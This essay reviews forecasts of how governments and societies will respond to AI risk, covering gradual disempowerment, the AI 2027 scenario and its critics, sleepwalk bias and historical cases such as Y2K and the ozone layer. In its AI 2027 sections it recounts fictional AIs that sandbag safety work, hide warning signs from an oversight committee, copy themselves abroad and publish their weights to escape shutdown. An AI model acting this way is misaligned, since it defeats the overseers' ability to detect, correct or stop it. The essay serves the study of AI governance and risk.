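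His main example, Covid, also shows that a crisis can either use up the capacity to respond or create more of it. The pandemic overwhelmed hospitals, but it led governments to spend enormous sums, and Britain approved a vaccine within a year of its first cases.

The polycrisis explanation predicts that dealing with one AI harm will leave institutions less able to deal with the next. For instance, a cybersecurity agency's backlog might grow with each wave of attacks, or a legislature might drop a biosecurity bill because it was busy with unemployment. Many simultaneous problems wouldn't be enough evidence for the explanation if institutions were handling each one as well as before. If one scandal led to rules that also reduced other dangers, that would be the opposite of the predicted effect.

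### People lose the means to resist

In the theory of gradual disempowerment, people lose the power to make institutions respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) begins with the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to treat them with some care, because they can refuse orders.

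This dependence is already weaker in oil states, whose rulers need less tax from the population and so answer to it less. They can also use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments could end up in the same position.

People might well notice this happening. The idea had reached mainstream news by October 2026, when CBS News's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". But each remedy relies on another institution that AI is also changing. Suppose voters make the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state needs very little from them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.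 A country that limits AI to protect its citizens may fall behind countries that don't. If people revolt, the government may be able to stop them with surveillance and autonomous weapons, without any human soldier's consent.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone. Chin still classes it as a gradual loss of control, in which harm builds up across many systems.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could gradually lose power but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and land, and could have AI systems invest for them. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to prevent it. Unless the AI was misaligned, a few people would probably end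 up with extreme power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual danger leaves time to study it and respond.

Kulveit answered, in *Also very rough response*, that formal power doesn't always remain real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over the money. Another commenter replied that kings did notice they were losing power, and that Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded. One of Kulveit's co-authors on the paper suggested that leaders could see the danger and still fail to cooperate because they couldn't agree on how to divide the gains. Some might accept a deal that kept them rich for a century and then left everything to their AI.

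Most citizens could not make institutions act for them whether power had passed to AI or to a few people who owned it. Society's ability to respond therefore depends little on whether the most powerful people would lose control of AI that did what they wanted, though the critic probably has the stronger argument on that question.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse, and treat people almost as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.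 Jedlička expects open conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost out to it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because he expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for example, may be better able to cushion job losses.

These examples show that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Success probably depends mostly on timing. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, and an uprising has a chance while soldiers might change sides. Resistance in the next few years would therefore have much better odds than resistance after AI had taken over most jobs and much of the security forces.

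Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements that could show the process under way, including AI's share of the economy, its share of major company decisions, and its role in writing laws and running security forces. High numbers would show that AI was replacing people. To show that people were also losing influence, there would have to be evidence that governments ignored large and lasting majorities more often as they came to rely less on wage taxes and human staff. If people who had lost their jobs to AI kept winning elections and securing higher benefits and limits on AI use, that would count against the theory.

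## AI 2027, in which governments react but keep competing

The governments in *AI 2027* respond to the danger. The White House sends officials into the leading AI company, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. In one of the two endings, humanity dies out anyway because the American and Chinese governments put most of their effort into staying ahead of each other.

### How the authors built the scenario

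Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. They started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. *AI 2027* went through many complete drafts this way. In the first ending they finished, everyone dies. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from the same starting point, which the AI Futures Project found harder because it had to reach a good outcome.

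AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. More than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical research.

The dates come from separate forecasts. One estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks AI can complete would take a person. In *AI 2027*, the calculation starts at 30 minutes and has to reach about a working year, which is roughly twelve doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, that would take four years. *AI 2027* assumes that each doubling is 15 percent easier than the last. If each one also takes 15 percent less time, the total falls to just under two years, and the coder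 arrives in March 2027. In a post on reactions to *AI 2027*, the team agreed that it should make clearer how much this assumption matters, though it had relied more on a second method, based on benchmark scores and the gap between benchmarks and real work.

Another forecast covers takeoff. For each stage, the authors estimate how long human researchers would need on their own, then how much AI help would shorten that time. They estimate that humans would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to AI that beats the best people at all AI research. In the forecast, AI multiplies the speed of research by five at the start of that stage and by 25 at the end, so the stage takes about four months. Later stages, estimated the same way, lead to superintelligence in December 2027.

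### The theft, the leak and the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By mid-2026 China has begun to nationalise its AI research and pool it around DeepCent, which is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence thinks it could steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, but perhaps only once, so it has to choose when to try.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of its research on algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain doesn't release it. The only people who know what it can do are the team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies.

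The next month OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President's advisers from the technology industry warn against it, and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's defence contract. The new terms come too late to stop Chinese hackers, who use an insider's administrator access to copy all the weights in small pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. This is the story's main case of unsanctioned deployment, because DeepCent can now run and retrain Agent-2 and OpenBrain can't stop it.

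A monitoring system catches the transfer, and the White House quickly puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

Over the summer the government becomes more involved and the project more secretive. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI Safety Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so the British learn nothing. Rival American companies ask for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but don't get them. By August the White House is drawing up plans to seize those rivals' data centres and to bomb China's. A much smaller group of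 officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but the administration prefers to extend its lead, and Chinese approaches lead to no agreement.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is misaligned and sabotages safety work that might expose it. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of the model and the copies do better on some safety tasks, as if the model had been doing them badly on purpose. The evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to go back to the previous model, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

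In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials and executives, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits calling for a pause, with support from India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Instead it sets up a ten-member Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

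### What each ending needs

The vote is 6–4 in both endings, in opposite directions, so two people changing their minds would turn one ending into the other.

| | Race | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's decision | Keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes | Restrict Agent-4 and investigate it |
| Safety work | The fixes hide the warning signs | Outside researchers help to expose Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down |
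| Relations with China | The President refuses a pause | The two countries sign a treaty in mid-2028 |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Outcome | AI kills humanity in 2030 | People survive, and a small committee may rule them |

The race ends in extinction only if the committee accepts reassuring evidence from the system it is supposed to be checking. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. China's leader, alarmed by his own safety researchers, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. Most Americans support talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he sides with them. Later, each country's AI tells its generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and the generals hand over more control.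 According to AI 2027, people probably lose their last plausible chance to regain control in December 2027, two months after the vote.

The slowdown requires much more of institutions. OpenBrain has to admit several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting one another. The President has to merge the computing power of five rival companies into OpenBrain without their leaders suing. The researchers have to build a safer system within months. Some of the new leaders fantasise about taking over the world. The leadership has to decide against it and keep the 2028 election mostly fair.

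Even then, the slowdown is brief. Superintelligence arrives only about four months later than in the race, and in February 2028 the President still chooses to try to beat China outright. The eventual treaty is mainly the work of the two countries' AI systems, and China's is misaligned and betrays its own government. The authors leave open whether the committee ever gives up its power. They describe this ending as muddling through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and recommend neither branch. (Their recommendation came later, in *AI 2040*.)

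### Why each reaction speeds up the race

Several assumptions put these decisions in so few hands and leave so little time for them:

- One American company leads. OpenBrain's rivals start out three to nine months behind.
- China has a single project, with about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain's 20 percent.
- The best models stay secret. The public gets a weaker version in July 2027 and learns about Agent-4 only from the leak.
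- A committee and a president decide. Congress, the courts, allies and voters can put pressure on them but never take the decision away from them.
- AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about nine months.

The strongest reason AI 2027 gives for expecting governments to keep competing is that automated research makes a small lead very valuable. By September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so it would lose about eight years' worth by pausing for two months. A president who believes that AI will decide the military balance won't give that up over a suspicious pattern in some test results.

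The Chinese government faces the same choice, and each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. After the theft, the US government guards OpenBrain more closely and attacks DeepCent, which gives the Chinese government a reason to move its chips to hardened sites. Secrecy makes each government assume the worst about its rival. A treaty could stop this, but neither government trusts the other to comply, and by late 2027 they have only weeks to work out how to verify compliance.

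This reasoning depends on the assumed speed of research. Steve Newman, one of the scenario's critics, pointed out that a process can't go much faster than its slowest part. If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, the whole can never go more than ten times faster. The authors endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that by the later stages AI does everything better than the best human researchers, so no tasks remain that only people can do. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could matter a great deal, but thought that much better judgment about which experiments to run might largely make up for it.

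According to Inference Magazine's more doubtful review of *AI 2027*, AI companies are already short of computing power for experiments, and superhuman coders would make research between 1.2 and 3 times faster, compared with five times in the scenario. At three times the normal speed, a two-month pause would lose six months of progress. A government could accept that loss much more easily, so the case for continued racing would be weaker even if the rivalry were just as bitter.

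The scenario might also encourage the race, because an official who concludes from it that China will race regardless has less reason to offer a deal. *AI 2027* isn't meant to be self-fulfilling, and its authors hope it won't come true. But the critique *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that people widely take the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China, more than about unsafe AI, and cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

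### The story is too smooth

Some of the most useful criticism of AI 2027 comes from people who are at least as worried as its authors. Max Harms wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. His best guess is also that AI will kill everyone within several years. He calls the scenario impressive but "unrealistically smooth".

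Harms objects to the method of choosing the most plausible next step each time. He argues that it leads to the planning fallacy, the mistake of scheduling a project as if nothing will go wrong, when something usually does. Over 30 months there could be a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack, huge tariffs on chips, a scandal that brings down an important chief executive, or a drastic law. Some surprises, such as a breakthrough in hardware, would speed AI up, but Harms argues that others could slow it down by more. Firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could hold research back for years, while a scenario that already reaches superintelligence in 2027 could be sped up only by months.

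The authors largely accept this. They were replying to an alternative scenario by a writer called Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Suppose, they wrote, that a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening. Each one probably won't happen, so none belongs in a story made of likely steps. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The smooth story can be likelier than any other single story and still probably be wrong. This is one reason why the authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence, which ranged from 2028 to 2035 when they published, were later than the date in the story. (They have revised their dates since.)

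The same method also filters out institutional responses, which is a bigger problem for anyone using the scenario to predict how governments will behave. Suppose that, in a given period, Congress has a 30 percent chance of passing a strict law, a court has the same chance of blocking a deployment, and an allied government has the same chance of cutting off an essential supply. A writer who includes only events that are more likely than not will leave out all three, so the story will contain no strong response even though at least one was likely. The authors' reply explains why their dates might be too early but doesn't address this problem.

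Harms expects institutions to do no better than they do in the story, with worse security, less concern for safety, and alarms so ambiguous that leaders learn to ignore them. He points out that even if 20 percent of Americans think AI is the top problem, most people still aren't taking it seriously. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would worry much about misalignment, and says that the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects disorder to delay the catastrophe but not prevent it. He still values delay highly because he thinks humanity will probably be safe if it reaches 2050 without a disaster or a handover to AI.

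### Institutions without friction

Other critics point to ordinary obstacles in markets and politics. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*, calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15 to 17 percent or more. The authors replied that the computing power used for the largest AI models grows about fourfold a year, so the tariffs would delay artificial general intelligence by a few months at most. They are probably right about tariffs, because at that rate a 17 percent setback takes about six weeks to make up. This reasoning doesn't apply to a law that bans training above a certain size, because growth can't make up for a limit that stays in force.

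The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI progress slows itself down as AI becomes more important, because companies turn into cautious corporate suppliers, serving customers uses up chips that researchers need, and society pushes back. The authors replied that in AI 2027 most of the development happens behind closed doors, before the public has much to push back against. Leicht had anticipated this reply. He thinks companies need successful products to justify ever larger investments, and governments need them to justify their support. The authors think private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the year or so that the intelligence explosion takes, and note that the company Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $30 billion without having made a product.

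One company's valuation is weak evidence that a whole industry could raise money this way, but secrecy is very important to the scenario. If companies have to keep releasing their best models, legislators and foreign governments learn what AI can do months earlier. Harms also doubts that the models would stay secret. He argues that companies publish models to attract talent and investors, and that their employees love to talk about success.

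The reviewer at Inference Magazine objects most to how the leaders behave. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee is "jubilant" at the chance of a decisive victory over China. He argues that nuclear powers don't usually think like that, because a country that expects to lose its deterrent may attack first, which gives both sides reason to preserve the balance and verify each other's abilities. He also finds it implausible that America's allies would be so irrelevant. Because the bad outcome depends on irresponsible choices, the scenario worries him less than one in which everyone acted defensibly and things still went wrong. But he admits that he can't easily say what a responsible leader should do, and some of the story's worst decisions don't look reckless at the time. When the committee votes to continue, the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and China is close behind.

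Harms and others also question whether one American company would be so far ahead. He writes that the leading companies are close together and stay close because researchers change jobs, publish results and gossip at parties. The AI Futures Project answered that most industries have a leader, and that during an intelligence explosion even a short lead in time becomes a large gap in ability. But its scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores the objection. In early 2027, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and the government is somewhat more competent than in AI 2027. After a hospital system's AI-written software update kills four patients, Congress passes a law requiring companies to submit their best models for national security tests. When joint testing suggests that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the President orders OpenBrain to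 shut it down, despite the risk of losing the race.

The shutdown works only in the United States. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it then copies itself to data centres around the world and publishes its weights, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. This responds to the researcher Wei Dai's objection that Agent-4 strangely does nothing to save itself in the original slowdown ending. The new scenario shows how strong action by one government could still fail. It doesn't isolate the effect of better institutions, because it also makes alignment slightly easier and AI more persuasive. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, criticises a different weakness in AI 2027, that defenders' technology barely improves while the AI's advances rapidly.

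Events have tested only the early part of the original story, since the theft of Agent-2, the leak and the committee's vote are all set in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable AI progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found the capability predictions largely on schedule but the social, economic and regulatory ones badly off. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, lists the Defense Department's dealings with AI companies as about a year ahead of schedule.

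## The view that people and governments will act in time

In many AI catastrophe scenarios, people see the danger and still do too little to prevent it. The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters expect this more often than it happens. Karl Marx, for instance, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental collapse, shortages of natural resources and mass computer failures in the year 2000. Schubert thinks most of these could have become catastrophes, but that people worked hard to prevent them, which the forecasters didn't account for.

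He suggests two causes of this sleepwalk bias. One is that extending a trend is much easier than predicting how people will interrupt it. Anyone can divide the world's known oil reserves by yearly consumption and get a date when the oil will run out. To allow for people's reactions, a forecaster has to guess how high prices will go, what new drilling methods engineers will invent and which other fuels customers will switch to.

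The other cause is that people blur the difference between predicting and warning, and have a motive to do so. "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" is a weak warning, because people expect somebody to act. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more frightening and so more likely to prompt action.

When a reader compared Schubert's claim to a "law" proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming, Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, only less often than others expect. He treats this bias as one reason to worry less about threats to humanity's survival, though other reasons might outweigh it. He allows that people who study such threats may have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected.

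### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction of disaster can make the disaster less likely, which makes the prediction wrong. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p, and the real chance of disaster once people have heard it is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

To use made-up numbers, if the forecaster announces no risk, nobody does anything and the real risk is 60 percent. If the forecaster announces 60 percent, people take precautions and the real risk falls to 30 percent. Only an announcement of 40 percent is accurate, because people then do just enough to bring the risk down to 40 percent.

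*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, describes this as a paradox. A commenter replied that an accurate forecast usually exists. If the real chance changes smoothly with the announced one, the two must match at some value. If people react abruptly, they may never match. For example, if the risk stays at 60 percent because a government ignores every forecast below 50 percent, but falls to 10 percent because it acts on any forecast of 50 percent or more, no forecast can be right.

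The commenter's point implies that self-defeat doesn't fully excuse a forecast that was too gloomy. But forecasters can get the number right only if they know how strongly people will react to the forecast, which is hard to predict. The essay instead recommends two conditional forecasts, one assuming that people respond and one assuming that they don't. This would also help climate scientists, who are often gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. The essay says this is because they fear that accounting for new climate policies in a forecast would remove the pressure to adopt them.

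Optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating. Schubert warned that it would be dangerous to respond to sleepwalk bias by doing less about threats to humanity's survival, since people's efforts are the reason to expect a better outcome.

### When people do sleepwalk

Readers of Schubert's essay answered with disasters that people had failed to avoid, including the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert then added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

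- **Too little time:** the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- **Poor visibility:** it is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it. Schubert's examples are the 2008 crisis and possibly artificial general intelligence.
- **Low salience:** people can see the danger, but voters care more about immediate problems, as with climate change.
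- **Conflict or free-riding:** rivals can't settle their differences, as in 1914, or each country leaves the costs to the others.
- **Unexpected technical difficulty:** the problem turns out to be harder to solve than people thought.

Schubert guesses that people don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that don't. If so, they are too pessimistic about many problems and too optimistic about a few, which could include AI. A forecaster would then have to examine each danger separately.

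### Barnett's case for expecting regulation

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI's economic and social effects, made a similar argument about AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He published it in November 2023, as Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit and just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Leading scientists had also signed a statement that AI could cause extinction, and Congress was holding hearings. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little economic effect. Barnett concluded that Hobbhahn's story, among others, was wrong to assume that humanity would be inattentive.

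Barnett thinks the assumption was most apparent in stories of sudden takeover. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, said he imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". In this version of the single-project scenario, a small team needs only a few deep insights, and its AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours, before governments have anything to regulate. Instead, large companies have developed AI, sold it to the public and raised tens of billions of dollars. Some of Barnett's readers objected that the basement was mainly a metaphor for how few insights the team would need. One still expected the final leap to take months.

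Barnett gives three reasons to expect serious regulation. People think ahead and often take advice from well-informed experts. AI will improve noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to demonstrate and study its failures. People also naturally want to avoid being killed by AI.

These reasons cover only some of Schubert's conditions. Gradual progress would give people time and make the danger visible, and the wish to stay alive would make it salient. None of the three reasons deals with conflict between countries, which defeats the governments in *AI 2027*. Barnett accepts that making AI safe might be so technically difficult that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, but he sees no strong evidence for this.

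Barnett's most precise forecast is a 60 to 90 percent chance that, before 2035, the United States will adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Companies might have to test a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its weights, or have a second model check its answers for lies. Barnett raises the range to 75 to 94 percent if transformative AI arrives before 2035.

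The forecast is partly a reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had told Barnett that he didn't expect governments to adopt any testing system that could withstand a deceptive AI. Both men could be right, because Barnett predicts sensible rules but says the methods might not be foolproof. The forecast could also come true without the rules coming in time, because a law passed in 2034 would count even if AI had become dangerous years earlier.

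Other forecasters have been less confident about stricter rules. In October 2024, 27 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would, before 2035, require companies to have accredited outsiders test certain AI systems for risks of global catastrophe. By June 2026, the estimate had fallen to 45 percent, with 34 people taking part. In February 2026, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave an 82 percent chance to rules on uncovering AI deception before 2035, although the site had just settled *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* as a no. Few people took part in the Metaculus forecast, but together the estimates suggest that forecasters consider some rule about deception much more likely than compulsory testing by accredited outsiders.

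Barnett worries more about bad regulation than about no regulation. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. It banned people from breaking digital locks even when they weren't infringing copyright, and may have discouraged research on cryptography. In his *Quick takes* in April 2024, Barnett wrote that societies tend to regulate technology too much, and that he struggled to name a technology they clearly regulated too little. Ryan Greenblatt replied with two examples, synthetic biology and experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

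This leads Barnett to favour expert work on policy over public campaigns for AI safety. A commenter objected that people worried about AI risk had helped create the attention of 2023, so it didn't show what would happen without them. Barnett thought it fairly pointless to predict a world without their efforts, since they would almost certainly continue. That is reasonable for a forecast, but his advice needs a further argument, because campaigners deciding whether to stop need to know what would happen if they did. The commenter also called the summit's declaration vague, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Barnett had said he was predicting a trend towards stricter rules as AI became more powerful, so neither point refutes him by itself.

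### The year-2000 problem

People who expect society to act in time often cite the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so 2000 would appear as 00 and some computers might shut down or give wrong answers. In KSJD's radio interview *Y2K* (2024), the historian Zachary Loeb says that computer specialists began to take this seriously in 1993, after an article entitled "Doomsday 2000". Despite such headlines, they thought they could fix the problem if they acted. Congress held its first hearing on the problem in 1996.

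In February 1999, with less than a year to go, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that national emergency planning was "just beginning" and that company boards wrongly saw Y2K as a matter for technicians. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), listed hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite, but no serious disruption. The United States had spent about $100 billion on the problem, which the committee considered justified.

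The calm abroad surprised the committee. One explanation it gave was that forecasters had underestimated how much repair work other countries would do in the last two months of 1999. Countries that started late had copied tools and methods from those that started early. This fits Schubert's theory very well, because forecasters had seen a slow start and expected the slow pace to continue.

But the forecasters had also overestimated the danger. In late 1998 they expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and medical devices, to fail. Tests a year later suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

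The economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he notes that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. He thinks most organisations should have fixed faults as they appeared. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 percent of failures in 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year, so there was little reason to fear many such failures in 2000.

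The Senate committee answered that the latecomers had benefited from American work and that America used more computers. Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers too, and that borrowed knowledge couldn't have saved it if engineers really had to check every device. Italy is the closest thing to a control group, and its experience suggests that far less work would have been enough, but not that none was needed, because Italy did repair its critical systems. John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's Y2K council, testified that everyone he knew who had worked on the problem believed they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure, according to the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*. These workers knew the systems best, but they also had the most reason to believe their work had mattered.

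Quiggin attributes the spending to managers' fear of blame. A manager who waited and suffered a breakdown could expect a lawsuit, while one who spent too much could say that the precautions had worked. Looking back in *Y2K*, he adds that governments acted on Y2K with almost no peer-reviewed research into how serious it was, whereas decades of research on climate change have not produced vigorous action. Y2K is therefore good evidence that institutions can mobilise before a disaster, but weaker evidence that they prevented one or that they respond in proportion to the danger.

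### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is a better example of averted harm, because scientists could measure the damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to restrict these chemicals. The treaty has halted 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

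The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) notes in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that every country has ratified the ozone treaty, and it expects ozone to return to its 1980 level if current policies continue. The long-term trend is much better evidence than a small hole in a single year, since WMO (2025) attributes the low ozone loss of 2024 partly to natural causes.

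The danger of CFCs was hard to see at first. They had passed the usual industrial safety tests, and for decades nobody considered what they might do thirty miles up. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, called the treaty's success "a near thing" in Senate testimony in 2005.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone loss was better suited to a mainly technological solution than many other environmental problems. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* adds that progress on substitutes began well before the ozone treaty and made it easier to agree.

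Free-riding was a threat, since any country could have kept making cheap CFCs while others paid to replace them. According to an account from the American diplomatic archive ADST, the negotiators reduced this threat by sharing the costs and bringing industry into the talks. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains that poorer countries had separate obligations and received help, and that governments could tighten the rules as evidence grew. Good policy can therefore change some of Schubert's conditions. A scenario writer who assumes that countries will never cooperate has to explain why no such bargain is possible.

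### 1914, 2008 and Covid-19

In 1914, European leaders had 37 days between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Britain's entry into the war. That was enough time to negotiate, although Austria-Hungary's ultimatum gave Serbia only 48 hours to reply. *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark's history, portrays leaders who watched events closely but failed to see the horror they were about to cause. The German historian Fritz Fischer had argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a general war to gain power. If Fischer was right, more warnings might not have helped, because they had already accepted the risk.

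Regulators had years to act before the 2008 financial crisis. The economist Raghuram Rajan warned leading central bankers in 2005 that new financial products were making the system more dangerous, and many dismissed the warning. Banks had hidden much of the risk in complicated securities, and a bank that stopped selling them would have lost business to its rivals. The official American inquiry concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed regulators as well as banks, although four of its ten members dissented.

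After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, governments rescued banks within weeks and probably prevented a second Great Depression. They limited the harm but did not avert it. This is little comfort in scenarios where an AI takes control permanently, because the response has to succeed before the harm occurs.

Warnings about a pandemic were common before Covid-19. An international panel set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) called February 2020 a lost month, because most countries waited to see what would happen even after the WHO had declared an emergency. Britain's public inquiry found that the government had prepared for the wrong disease, influenza. In November 2025 the inquiry described the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". Delay was especially harmful because infections spread quickly. If cases double every three and a half days,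 waiting one week makes the outbreak four times as large.

Taiwan and South Korea, which both had recent experience of dangerous coronaviruses, acted early in the Covid-19 pandemic on much the same information as governments that waited. Scientists then developed vaccines faster than almost anyone had expected.

The table shows how far each of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking applied before the harm occurred or people averted it. The scores are rough judgments.

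| Case | Too little time | Poor visibility | Low salience | Conflict or free-riding | Unexpected technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ozone layer | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| 1914 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| 2008 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

### Why these cases can't settle the question

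The failures score worse than the successes, as Schubert would expect, but this only weakly supports his theory. He wrote the conditions partly to explain 1914 and 2008, so they were almost bound to fit. Anyone scoring the cases also knows how they ended, and could easily defend different scores. For example, 1914 could count as a case of unexpected technical difficulty, because on 1 August the Kaiser wanted to send his army only against Russia and his chief of staff told him it was impossible to change the plan.

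The answer also depends on which cases are chosen. Adams's list, which includes famine, nuclear war and the end of oil, makes people look very good at avoiding disaster, but a list with the Titanic and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union would make them look very bad at it. Some of the supposedly averted dangers may never have been real. Other cases are hard to classify. One of Schubert's readers counted climate change as a disaster that had happened despite warnings, while *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* credits the warnings with large investments in green technology.

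Memory also distorts the record. Loeb observes that when people prevent a crisis, others often remember the crisis as a joke. And any historical list is compiled by survivors, so it cannot include a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Another of Schubert's readers proposed collecting a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, though he thought it would be hard. Researchers would need to choose the sample without looking at the outcomes, perhaps by taking every danger in a set of old government risk assessments, including those that everyone has forgotten. For each one, they would need to record:

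- what the authors said would happen, by when, and whether they were predicting or warning
- how strong a response the authors expected, and how strong it was
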